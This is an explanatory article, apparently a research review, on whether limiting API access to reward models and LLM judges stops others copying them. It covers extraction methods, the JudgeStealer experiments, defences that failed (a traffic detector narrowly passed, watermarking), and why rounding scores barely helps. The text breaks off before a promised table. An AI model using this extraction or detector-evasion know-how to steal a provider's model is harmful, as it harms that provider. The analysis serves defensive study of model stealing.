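# Can restricting API access to reward models limit copying of their judgements?

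## What a reward model returns and what it means to copy one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these numbers to train them, to pick the best of several drafts and to filter training data. Building a good reward model takes many comparisons between responses and a lot of trial and error. Its owner may therefore prefer to sell its judgements without releasing the model. Customers then send responses through an API (an interface that lets one program query another over a network) and get judgements back.

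Anyone who can buy a reward model's judgements can also train on them. With enough of them, a customer can build a second model that gives much the same judgements, and stop paying for the first. The provider can respond by hiding the scores, returning only rankings, capping the number of queries or altering the answers. How much these measures help depends on what the answers contain and what the copier wants them for.

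### From comparisons to scores

People find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give calibrated marks, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out. So the raw material of a reward model is a pile of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952. It gives the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ as

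$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The margin is the first response's score minus the second's. At a margin of 0, the first response wins 50% of the time. At 0.7 it wins about 67% of the time, and at 2.4 about 92%.

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. The developer takes an existing language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjusts the whole thing to make this loss small across the comparisons, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

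$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the model scores the chosen response 0.7 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.40. If it scores the rejected response 0.7 higher, the loss is about 1.10, and training adjusts the model more.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no predicted preference, and the training data fix the scores only up to a constant. That constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because the comparisons are always between responses to the same prompt. A score of 2.1 therefore means little without another score for the same prompt. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment with ten reward models, all trained on the same data, in which the variance of the scores for identical responses ran from 3 to 14. Some of that spread could come from the free constant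 rather than from disagreement about which response is better. When measuring how closely a copy matches the original, it is therefore safer to compare margins and orderings than raw scores.

Real preferences may not fit the assumption. A group of people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent that. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases training yields the scores whose predicted preferences are closest, in a precise statistical sense, to those in the data.

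An LLM judge also evaluates responses, but it is a general language model prompted to score, compare or rank them. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that contains instructions to act as an impartial judge, weigh factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, give a brief explanation, and end with a verdict for one assistant, the other, or a tie. The provider can change the criteria quickly by editing the prompt, whereas a reward model's criteria come from its training data. The judge can also give reasons, which a reward model usually can't, but its verdicts may shift with the wording of the prompt or the order of the responses.

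Dedicated reward models can be strong for their size. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over a hundred models on picking the best of four responses. A reward model with 8 billion parameters came first with 84.1%, while the best general-purpose model acting as judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5%. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since, but the result shows why a small specialised model might be worth copying.

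### What an interface can return

Suppose a prompt asks a model to explain to a child why the sky is blue, and the provider's reward model (from here on the target model) scores three responses, A, B and C, at 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3. The provider can return this information in several forms, which the table lists roughly from most to least revealing.

| Form of answer | What comes back | What the customer loses compared with the row above |
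|---|---|---|
| Score with written reasons | 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3, each with a sentence or two of explanation | |
| Exact score | 2.1, 1.4, −0.3 | The explanations |
| Rounded score | 2, 1, 0 | The true gaps: A leads B by 0.7 and B leads C by 1.7, but both now look like 1 |
| Ranking | A, then B, then C | The size of every gap |
| Pairwise preference | For A against B: A | C's place, unless the customer pays for more queries |
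| Accept or reject, with the bar at 1 | Accept, accept, reject | Which of A and B is better |

Anyone with exact scores can work out the rankings and preferences, but can't recover exact scores from rankings or preferences alone. For example, the order "A, B, C" fits scores of 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3 as well as it fits 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases a method for copying judges on this asymmetry.

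The last row, accept or reject, is a slight misfit because it gives at most one yes or no per response but compares every response with the same standard. A ranking doesn't do this, so three excellent answers and three terrible ones can produce the same ranking. Reward models and LLM judges also tend to occupy different rows. Written reasons come from judges, and judges' scores are often already rounded because providers typically ask for whole-number scores out of ten.

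Research on copying image classifiers similarly ranks interfaces by how much they reveal. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) covers interfaces that return only the winning class (a hard label), ones that add probabilities (soft labels), and ones that give the raw numbers behind those probabilities. Jagielski and colleagues expect that more access generally makes copying more effective. That is a reasonable guess for reward models too, but it needs its own evidence.

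### The copying loop

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a model by querying it and training on its answers. The copy is called a surrogate, but *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers, also found the names "substitute", "knockoff", "student" and "clone". Extraction is a form of distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, and owners often permit distillation.

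The copier first collects prompts and responses, for which public prompt sets and any few language models are enough. The copier then submits the responses to the target model, up to the query budget, which is the number of answers the copier can obtain. Finally, the copier trains the surrogate, usually starting from an existing language model. If the interface returns scores, the surrogate learns to predict them. If it returns preferences, the copier can reuse the loss given above, with the target's preferences in place of human ones.

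Finally, the copier checks how often the surrogate and target agree on prompts not used in training. The prompts must be new because three scored responses to one prompt yield three heavily overlapping pairs, and splitting those pairs between the training and test sets inflates the measured agreement. The copier can also repeat the process several times, using the current surrogate to choose which responses to send next. Oliynyk and colleagues connect this to active learning, an older field in which the expensive source of answers was normally a human expert.

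### Being right and agreeing with the target

Jagielski and colleagues made it standard to distinguish a copy's accuracy from its fidelity. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the target's answer, right or wrong. If the target scores long, confident, mistaken responses too highly, a copy with high fidelity makes the same error, while one with high accuracy does not.

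A surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the target can differ widely. Suppose target and surrogate each pick the better of two responses 80% of the time. They agree on every pair if they make the same mistakes, on 68% of pairs if their mistakes are independent, and on only 60% if their mistakes never coincide. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a surrogate is a copy. Papers, including the one by Sun and colleagues, often label a column "accuracy" when it measures agreement with the target.

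Evidence from classifiers suggests that this method cannot produce a perfect copy. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small network that sorts pictures of clothing, using details of the original's training set-up. The copies matched the original on about 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures doctored to fool the original, and 60.2% of random noise images. Chance differences in training, such as the order of the examples, were enough to cause the mismatches. The percentages are unlikely to be the same for reward models, which are far larger and read text. But a fidelity figure applies only to the kind of input tested, and fidelity can be much lower on other kinds.

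### What the copier wants it for

The simplest use of a surrogate is to grade responses, for instance to pick the best of sixteen drafts. Accuracy matters most for this use. Malik and colleagues ran this selection with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected. A copier with this aim has no reason to reproduce the target's mistakes and would prefer a surrogate that avoids them.

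A surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work for training another language model. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, where a language model generates responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good results, provided they suited the model being trained. Results dropped sharply when the reward model's base model came from a different family from that model's, even for top scorers. This is mildly bad news for providers, because a middling copy may be good enough. The copier also chooses the surrogate's base model, so the surrogate may even suit the copier's own model better than the original would.

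Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a language model currently produces, however accurately it orders them. A surrogate could therefore order every pair as the target does, and so have perfect fidelity on preferences, but still train a language model slowly because its margins are close to zero. Training also steers the language model towards whatever the surrogate overrates, so errors that hardly matter when the surrogate is used for grading can grow. Past some point, increasing the surrogate's reward no longer increases the target's, an effect called over-optimisation.

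Someone may also want a surrogate to study the target's weaknesses offline, where the provider can't see what they are doing. Jagielski and colleagues call this reconnaissance, as opposed to theft. The copier might look for responses that the target overrates, then submit them wherever the target does the grading. A surrogate that is always right is useless for this, because the copier needs one that makes the same errors as the target. It has to match those errors on unusual inputs, where the clothing copies did worst, so this aim is the hardest for a copy to meet.

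Using the target directly as a training signal is different from copying it. A developer can send each batch of a language model's responses to the provider and train the model on the verdicts straight away, without building a surrogate. The language model learns to write responses that the target rates highly, but once access ends, the developer has nothing that can grade new ones. A cap on queries restricts this developer more than one who is building a surrogate, because every batch needs new verdicts. Eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts require 80,000 scores. Returning only pairwise preferences instead of scores may not hinder the developer much, because methods exist for training a language model on such preferences alone.

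### Agreement that costs no queries

If a surrogate agrees with the target on 85% of fresh pairs, we can't judge that figure without knowing how often a competent model trained without the target's answers would agree with the target. That second rate is called the zero-query baseline. Guessing gives 50% agreement on pairs, 25% on picking the best of four and about 17% on the exact order of three. The baseline is much higher than that because many responses are better for reasons that any decent judge would recognise.

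The best estimate so far of how often two different judges agree comes from LLM judges. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 of them compared the same 50,013 pairs of responses, and on average two judges chose the same winner 74.0% of the time. A surrogate that agrees with its target 85% of the time has therefore closed 11 of the 26 points between that baseline and a perfect copy, or about 42%. On the 11,524 pairs where at least a third of the judges sided with the minority, average agreement was 49.8%. That figure is low partly because the pairs were selected for disagreement, but this also makes them a much sharper test, since a surrogate that matches the target on 80% of them has learned something specific to the target.

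The baseline varies widely with the task and the judges. On tasks where an AI agent calls software tools, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports agreement from 70.4% for one pair of judges to 89.4% for another. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark on responding to computer break-ins, judges from three companies using one rubric gave the same score at 72% to 75% of the checkpoints. These judges gave matching scores, not just matching preferences, without access to one another's answers, so a shared rubric evidently contributes a lot to agreement.

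Some papers correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce, given how often each gives each verdict, and 1 when they always agree. The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matches the reference verdicts on 84.9% of cases in one benchmark, with a kappa of only 0.511. Kappa is still not enough for this purpose, because it doesn't remove the agreement that arises when both judges are competent.

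There is less evidence on dedicated reward models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how reward models score one-word answers to the same question, and finds that they differ in both the scale of their scores and how they rank the answers. Models' positions on a standard benchmark were associated with how similar their rankings were, which makes sense if the good models are all approaching the same human preferences. If so, the baseline similarity between models should rise as public reward models improve, even without copying.

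The fairest baseline is the best model the copier could have built without querying the target, ideally the same surrogate trained the same way on public data alone. Jagielski and colleagues included this baseline in their largest experiment, which copied an image classifier trained on a billion private images. A network trained on public labels alone reached 95.11% fidelity, measured on each model's top five predictions. Replacing those labels with the target's answers to about 1.3 million queries raised fidelity to 96.24%. Public preference data are noisier than image labels, and people disagree about them more, so querying a reward model may well raise fidelity by more than one point.

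## Experiments that copied judges and a reward model

The most direct evidence on copying comes from JudgeStealer, a method that Sun and colleagues presented in August 2026 and used on four LLM judges and one dedicated reward model. In the main experiments, the surrogate models learned from final answers alone, without probabilities or written reasons, so access was already fairly restricted.

### Turning scores into preferences and rankings

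Copying a judge's scores, preferences and rankings separately takes three sets of queries. JudgeStealer buys only scores and derives the rest from them.

This works only if a judge's scores predict its other verdicts. Averaged over the judges, preferences derived from scores matched direct comparisons 88.70% of the time, and rankings derived from scores matched direct rankings 88.67% of the time. Direct comparisons and direct rankings agreed with each other 94.95% of the time. Ties may explain part of the difference. The judges scored in whole numbers from 1 to 10, so two responses can both get an 8 even when the judge would prefer one in a direct comparison.

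Weaker judges were less consistent. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models, agreement between formats rose steadily with size, reaching nearly 90% for the model with 235 billion parameters. Stronger judges, which are the most worth copying, are therefore also the most exposed to this shortcut. For a conventional reward model, the shortcut should be exact because the model's preferences follow directly from its scores.

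The number of queries saved depends on how many responses the copier collects per prompt. Scoring $n$ responses takes $n$ queries and yields $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Sun and colleagues used three responses, so their three queries yielded three pairs, as many as three direct comparisons would have, but also supplied scores and a ranking. With ten responses, ten queries would yield 45 pairs, though these overlap so much that they hold far less information than 45 separate comparisons.

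JudgeStealer also tries to make its queries more useful by favouring prompts that differ from earlier ones, leave the surrogate unsure, or expose the surrogate's biases towards long responses or a particular order. When Sun and colleagues turned this selection off and kept everything else the same, pairwise agreement with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell by only 1.3 percentage points on one set of prompts and 4.3 on another. A final round of training on all three formats together mattered more for scores. Without it, the surrogate reproduced GPT-5.4's exact score 27% of the time instead of 38%, probably because it had partly forgotten how to score while learning to compare and rank.

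### How closely the copies agreed

The four judges were GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter version of UniRRM. Prompts came from two public collections, Alpaca and GPT4All, and a pool of 25 language models wrote the responses. The table gives the results on Alpaca for a surrogate with 1.7 billion parameters. "Random" means a surrogate trained on the target's answers to randomly chosen queries, spread over all three formats.

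| Target | Same pairwise verdict: JudgeStealer | Same pairwise verdict: random | Same ranking of three: JudgeStealer | Same ranking of three: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.1% | 56.3% | 63.5% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.2% | 78.9% | 53.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.8% | 82.7% | 62.3% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.0% | 82.6% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| UniRRM | 83.6% | 76.7% | 79.7% (best response only) | 74.0% (best response only) |

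Random querying did surprisingly well, although it beat JudgeStealer in only five of 96 comparisons across the main results for the four judges. It produced a better pairwise copy of Claude than JudgeStealer did, and it mostly outperformed three published methods for copying language models that Sun and colleagues also tried. A copy made with one of those methods agreed with Claude on just 2% of pairs, far below chance, so it had probably stopped producing usable verdicts. Providers should therefore worry about copying by ordinary customers with standard training scripts, as well as by clever attackers.

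Only the UniRRM row was measured on a reward model, and UniRRM is an unusual one. According to *UniRRM*, the paper that introduced it, the model writes criteria suited to the task and reasons through them before it judges. That makes it closer to an LLM judge than to a conventional reward model. Conventional reward models may well be easier to copy, since their scores and preferences can't contradict each other, but this experiment didn't include one. The surrogate's scores differed from UniRRM's by 0.64 on average, on a scale of 1 to 5. How accurate that is depends on how widely UniRRM's scores vary. If nearly all of them fell between 3 and 4, a surrogate that always answered 3.5 would have a smaller average error.

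Larger surrogates copied GPT-5.4 more closely, though most of the gain in pairwise agreement came by 4 billion parameters. With all parameters trained, pairwise agreement on Alpaca was about 78% at 1.7 billion parameters, 88% at 4 billion and 91% at 32 billion. On GPT4All it was 87% at 4 billion and 86% at 32 billion. Rankings continued to improve beyond 4 billion parameters, with the surrogate reproducing GPT-5.4's full order of three Alpaca responses 69% of the time at 4 billion and 78% at 32 billion.

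The largest copy thus agreed with GPT-5.4's comparisons about as often as the judges' own scores agreed with their own comparisons. However, it reproduced GPT-5.4's exact score only about half the time, and came within one point about 73% of the time. A customer comparing two drafts would hardly notice these mismatches, but one who needs drafts to score above a fixed threshold might.

Surrogates agreed with GPT-5.4 on pairwise comparisons much more often when it returned its reasoning along with its scores. On Alpaca, agreement rose from 77% to 88% for the 1.7-billion-parameter surrogate and from 56% to 85% for the random-query surrogate. JudgeStealer's rate of exact score matches barely changed. Part of the rise in agreement may not be due to GPT-5.4, because a separate model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the reasons that JudgeStealer attached to the derived preferences and rankings. The surrogate also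 learned to reason before answering, which can help a small model whatever the source of the reasons. Providers that return explanations can still expect closer copies.

### What a small query budget buys

Reaching the 77% agreement with GPT-5.4 took 600 queries, covering three responses to each of 200 prompts. Selection and training took about 66 minutes on a machine with Nvidia H200 chips.

Sun and colleagues then varied the budget from 0.5% to 10% of the available prompts. At 0.5%, the surrogate already matched more than 70% of GPT-5.4's pairwise verdicts and came within one point of about half its scores. With a pool of 18,000 prompts, that is 90 prompts and 270 scores. Larger budgets improved the surrogate's results in all three formats, but more for comparisons and rankings than for scores. A likely explanation is that a surrogate can learn roughly what earns a 7 from a few hundred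 examples, but needs many combinations of responses to distinguish two of similar quality.

Judging by these numbers, a cap is unlikely to stop copying. A limit of 270 scores a month would severely restrict most honest uses of a judge and still allow a rough copy within the first month. But the surrogate started as a language model trained to follow instructions, so it is unclear how much of the first 70% came from the 270 scores.

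### Three tests of defences

Sun and colleagues tested a traffic detector, a method meant to spoil answers for training, and a watermark.

The detector measures how far each query lies from a customer's earlier ones and checks whether the distances follow a bell curve. It raises an alarm when a statistic, which is 1 for a perfect fit, falls below 0.9223. JudgeStealer's queries scored 0.9370 with one surrogate and 0.9240 with the other. Sun and colleagues call both clearly above the threshold, but the second passed by only 0.0017. They give one value per surrogate and no spread over repeated runs, so another draw of prompts might well have set off the alarm. They also don't report how often the detector flags honest customers, and without that rate the threshold means little. The experiment replayed answers collected in advance, so it did not test a provider's live monitoring. Even a detector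 that caught JudgeStealer's way of choosing prompts would remove only a small part of the threat, because choosing them that way added so little.

The second defence retrains the target's final layer so that its outputs teach a student model less while remaining useful to customers. Pairwise agreement fell from 80.3% to 80.1% for one surrogate and from 73.0% to 72.3% for the other. The method suits this task poorly because it was designed for longer text, where a model can shift its probabilities over hundreds of words without spoiling the answer. A judge asked for a single number can't do this. If 7 remains the most likely score, the copier usually still receives a 7, and if another score becomes more likely, honest customers get a different judgement too.

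The watermark had the same problem. It nudges the target towards certain words so that a model trained on its text favours them too and can be detected. The watermarked target, Qwen3-32B, scored 6.9 on a test that counts anything above 4 as detection, while the two surrogates scored −0.2 and −0.3. But the scoring prompt demanded "ONLY a numeric score", so the copier received almost no text that could carry the watermark. The result is therefore little evidence about how watermarks would perform in judges that write a paragraph of reasons.

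Sun and colleagues didn't try the second defence or the watermark on UniRRM. More importantly, they didn't add noise to the scores or round them more coarsely, which are the obvious defences for a reward model's owner to try. Their results show that the three defences they tested did little to protect judges that answer with a number or a short verdict, but not that every way of altering answers would fail.

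### Agreement without a baseline

Sun and colleagues do not report how often the surrogate agreed with UniRRM before training, or how often the same surrogate would agree if trained only on public preference data. It is therefore unknown how much of the 83.6% agreement came from UniRRM's answers.

Other studies offer only rough substitutes, because their tasks differ. In the comparison of 21 judges described earlier, two judges chose the same winner 74% of the time on average. If that figure held for UniRRM, the surrogate would have closed a bit over a third of the gap between 74% and perfect agreement. The judges in JudgeStealer could declare ties, so GPT-5.4 needs a comparison that includes them. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, compared three judges that could also declare ties, and pairs of them gave the same verdict 66% to 76% of the time. The small surrogate's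 77% agreement with GPT-5.4 is only just above that range, so it is weak evidence of copying, but the large one's 91% looks like real copying.

The rules for counting agreement can change these figures by more than most defences do. When *MindTailor* left out every case where either judge declared a tie, agreement rose to between 82% and 91%. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which studied judges of AI agents' tool use, agreement averaged 79.1% when the judges could see a reference answer and 92.6% when they couldn't. The second figure was higher mainly because the prompt pushed the judges towards the same few verdicts. Sun and colleagues give no figure corrected for chance agreement, so this effect could have raised their percentages somewhat.

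Sun and colleagues tested the surrogates only on new prompts from the collections used to train them, with responses from the same pool of models. They also didn't train a language model on a copied reward. A copy that agrees with UniRRM on 84% of ordinary pairs could still fail as a training reward because of over-optimisation.

### How distilled judges do on unfamiliar tasks

Developers have been training small judges on large judges' verdicts for years, usually to save money. Their results partly make up for the lack of a test on unfamiliar prompts, but developers usually measure how often the small judge is right rather than how often it agrees with the large one.

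*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examined four fine-tuned judges, including JudgeLM-7B, which was trained on GPT-4's verdicts. On test data that GPT-4 had labelled in the same way, JudgeLM-7B matched 82.4% of the labels and a later version of GPT-4 matched 84.2%, so by this measure the copy was almost as good as GPT-4.

JudgeLM-7B did much worse on other benchmarks. On one made up of multi-turn conversations, it scored 48.7%, against GPT-4's 66.9%. The largest gaps appeared on LLMBar, which includes pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other merely looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. On the four sets of such pairs, JudgeLM-7B scored between 23% and 47%, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. JudgeLM-7B did worse than guessing on all four, so it systematically preferred the response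 that merely looked better. It also lost much of GPT-4's flexibility, as adding a few worked examples to its prompt lowered its agreement on familiar data from 82.4% to 68.6%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that such judges become classifiers for one task. To test this, they trained a classifier with about a twentieth of the parameters on the same data, and it matched 81.3% of the labels. The models trained on these data also agreed with one another far more than any of them agreed with GPT-4. The models had apparently learned the patterns of the dataset rather than how GPT-4 judges.

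In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), a language model wrote ordinary computer programs to do the judging. A committee of 21 programs reached 81.1% accuracy on the JudgeLM data, close to the 7-billion-parameter judge's figure, and eight programs reached 88.8% on data made for another judge, Prometheus. On three other datasets, the programs scored only 68% to 72%. If a few programs can match four verdicts in five, agreement of around 80% on familiar data may reflect very little judging ability. The same may be true of the smaller JudgeStealer copies, although nobody has run such programs on their test data.

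JudgeLM's base model is very old for this field, so its failures might simply reflect a weak starting point. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a more recent test with conventional reward models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 10,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. When trained only on GPT-4o's preferences, it scored 93.3% on easy chat comparisons, near GPT-4o's 96.1%. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, it scored 13.6% against GPT-4o's 48.2%. Like JudgeLM, the student favoured polished responses, but its bias was stronger.

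Zhou and colleagues narrowed the gap by taking more from the teacher. They asked GPT-4o for scores as well as preferences and trained the student to reproduce the margin between the two responses, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \big[(r_w - r_l) - (s_w - s_l)\big]^2$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the student's scores for the better and worse response and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the teacher's. They also had GPT-4o make small corrections to bad responses, which produced pairs that differed in quality but hardly in style, and trained the student on GPT-4o's own answers. Together these changes raised the hard score from 13.6% to 32.2%. An interface that only judges would supply the scores but neither the corrections nor the answers, so a copier would have to get those from another model.

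In the same experiments, Zhou and colleagues also trained the same student on labels from a public preference dataset with no teacher, which is close to a zero-query baseline. This student scored 43.2% on the hard comparisons. It averaged 73.8% on RewardBench, a broader benchmark, against 70.3% for the student trained on GPT-4o's preferences, though it did worse on easy chat, at 77.4%. The two students saw different response pairs, so the source of the labels wasn't the only difference between them, and these scores measure accuracy rather than agreement with GPT-4o. But a copier who only wants a good grader may get as much from free data as from thousands of paid preferences.

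Narrow training doesn't always hurt performance on other tasks. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on mathematics alone. Its accuracy on safety fell from 71.9% to 68.9%, but its accuracy on code rose from 86.8% to 91.6%, presumably because checking a proof is much like checking a program. They then combined three specialist judges into a single student judge by having each specialist grade every word of the student's reasoning. This method needs the specialists' probabilities for each word, which their owner has but an outside copier can't get from an interface that returns only verdicts.

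*Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that small judges trained on a teacher's verdicts inherit a preference for the teacher's own responses. So at least one kind of bias transfers along with the useful judgements, which is some encouragement for a copier who wants the target's quirks. The same work reduces the bias by adding a second, smaller model that doesn't share it.

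### Narrow copies and ageing copies

A surrogate's poor performance on unfamiliar tasks gives a provider limited protection, because the copier can choose training prompts from the task the surrogate will be used for. For example, a company that grades customer-service replies doesn't need its surrogate to judge proofs.

A partial copy can also reduce a provider's revenue from a copier who remains a customer. Huang and colleagues used fine-tuned judges for the half of cases where the judges' confidence was highest and sent the rest to GPT-4. With JudgeLM-7B, this raised the average score across four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, at half the API cost of sending every case to GPT-4. JudgeStealer's surrogates might work the same way if their confidence is equally informative.

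But even a copy made for one task can go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on responses from older, weaker language models and tested them on responses from newer, stronger ones. On competition mathematics, every judge did worse on the newer responses. A strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot, so they also trained judges on the newer responses and compared them with the original judges on the same test. The judges trained on newer responses did better every time, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, even when the responses came from the same models.

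These judges learned from correct answers, whereas a surrogate learns from a target's verdicts, so the size of the drop may not carry over to surrogates. The cause probably does, since a surrogate copied in 2026 has seen only the responses available in 2026. Updating it may take little training, though. When Singh and colleagues gave the old judges extra training on newer responses, two of the three did about as well on those responses as judges trained on them from scratch. A copier would need to return to the provider for fresh verdicts from time to time, so withdrawing access could still hurt the copier after the first copy exists.

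## Hiding or rounding the scores

A provider can try to make copying harder by rounding its scores, or by hiding them and returning only a verdict, such as whether a response passes. Researchers have tested both measures on classifiers, and some related ones on language models. The experiments in this section did not involve reward models, so how far their results apply to reward models is a matter of judgement.

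### What a score adds to a label

An image classifier's hard label for a picture might be "dog", while its soft label is 60% dog, 38% wolf and 2% cat. A surrogate trained on soft labels also learns that this dog looks rather like a wolf. Similarly, a reward model might return only "accept", or it might return a score of 2.1 where the threshold is 1. The score shows how far the response exceeded the threshold, and a surrogate can learn from many such scores how much each feature of a response matters.

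A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A whole-number score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, and a score between −5 and 5 with two decimals, which can take 1,001 values, carries at most about 10. Real answers carry less because many are predictable. Gibberish, for example, scores badly. Still, a copier who gets only yes-or-no answers should expect to need more of them than one who gets scores.

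Providers can also give scores away by accident. Suppose an interface hides the scores but reports a probability $p$ that response A beats response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p$ is the margin passed through the logistic function, and anyone can reverse that function:

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 67% means a margin of 0.7. This interface hides only the constant that comparisons never depended on.

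### Solving for a linear model

Exact scores are most revealing when the target is a linear model, which multiplies each of $d$ features of the input by a weight and adds an intercept:

$$r(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

There are $d+1$ unknowns, and each exact score gives one equation, so $d+1$ scores determine all the unknowns if the equations are independent. For example, if a model with two features scores −1 at (0, 0), 1.5 at (1, 0) and 4 at (0, 1), then $b = -1$, $w_1 = 2.5$ and $w_2 = 5$, so three queries are enough to copy it exactly.

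Now suppose the interface returns only "accept" for scores above 0 and "reject" otherwise. From the same three queries, the copier learns that the verdict changes somewhere between (0, 0) and (1, 0), and somewhere between (0, 0) and (0, 1). The copier can try the midpoint of each interval, keep the half where the verdict changes, and repeat. Ten more queries per interval locate the changes to within a thousandth, at 0.4 and 0.2. After 23 queries, the copier knows approximately where the boundary between accept and reject is, but not the scores, because a model with $b = -2$, $w_1 = 5$ and $w_2 = 10$ would give the same verdict on every input.

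Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, measured this difference on models they had trained as stand-ins for commercial ones. Their targets included logistic regressions, which pass a linear score through the logistic function to get a probability. With exact probabilities, they copied these perfectly from 41 queries on average. With labels alone, an older method that searches for the boundary needed about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many. A rougher method, which repeatedly retrained a surrogate on the inputs it was least sure about, matched the target on over 99% of inputs after 827 queries.

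For linear models with more than two classes, the average number of queries rose from 260 to 26,000, but 26,000 queries cost $13 at the lowest price Google then allowed for them, $0.50 per thousand. For small neural networks with one hidden layer, 5,410 queries with probabilities gave over 99.9% agreement, while 108,200 queries with labels alone gave 99.2%.

Some reward models may be vulnerable to the same equation solving, although this is an inference from the algebra, not an experimental result. Developers usually fine-tune a whole language model, which makes the score a very complicated function of the text. But a developer short of money might leave a public language model unchanged and train only the output layer. The score would then be a linear function of features that anyone with the public model could compute. A model of 8 billion parameters typically has 4,096 such features. A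 copier who knew which public model was used could calculate the whole output layer from 4,097 exact scores, so the provider would have a strong reason to hide them.

### Why rounding does so little

Rounding the scores makes each equation the attacker solves slightly wrong. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities of multi-class linear models to four or five decimals, their attack worked as well as before. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than copying from labels alone.

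Rounding protected decision trees better, which sort inputs into groups through a series of simple tests. The attack on trees identified each group by its exact confidence value, and rounding to three or four decimals gave many groups the same value. This severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but it didn't protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the attack could identify each group by that number. Tramèr and colleagues noted that a provider could round the predicted number too, but that this might hurt customers more. A reward model's owner faces the same problem because customers pay for the score.

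In *ES Attack*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020) found even less benefit from rounding. Their method copies image classifiers using pictures it generates. When the target rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the copy's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on three sets of images. On the fourth, handwritten digits, it rose from 92.0% to 96.7%. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack. But even when the target rounded every probability to 0 or 1, the copies for handwritten digits and Japanese characters were right more than 80% of the time.

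Rounding does so little because its errors differ from one response to the next, so training on many responses averages them out. Suppose the owner of the earlier reward model with 4,097 unknowns rounds its scores to one decimal. The rounding errors have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If they behave like random noise, fitting the output layer to about 41,000 scores, ten times the number of unknowns, would reproduce the unrounded scores with a typical error of about 0.01, roughly a third of the error in the rounded scores.

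Coarser rounding also hurts honest customers. If the scores of responses to one prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, rounding to one decimal produces ties in about 3% of pairs, and rounding to whole numbers produces ties in about 27%. The copier can discard the ties and buy scores for other pairs, but a customer choosing between two particular drafts can't switch to a different pair.

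### Copying classifiers from labels alone

Hiding the scores completely should hurt a copier more than rounding them, and sometimes it does, but it had very little effect in the experiment that most resembles copying a reward model. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied text classifiers built on BERT, an early language model that Google had released publicly. Their surrogates also started from BERT, and their queries were scrambled or ordinary text from Wikipedia. The table compares surrogates trained on the target's probabilities with those trained on its labels.

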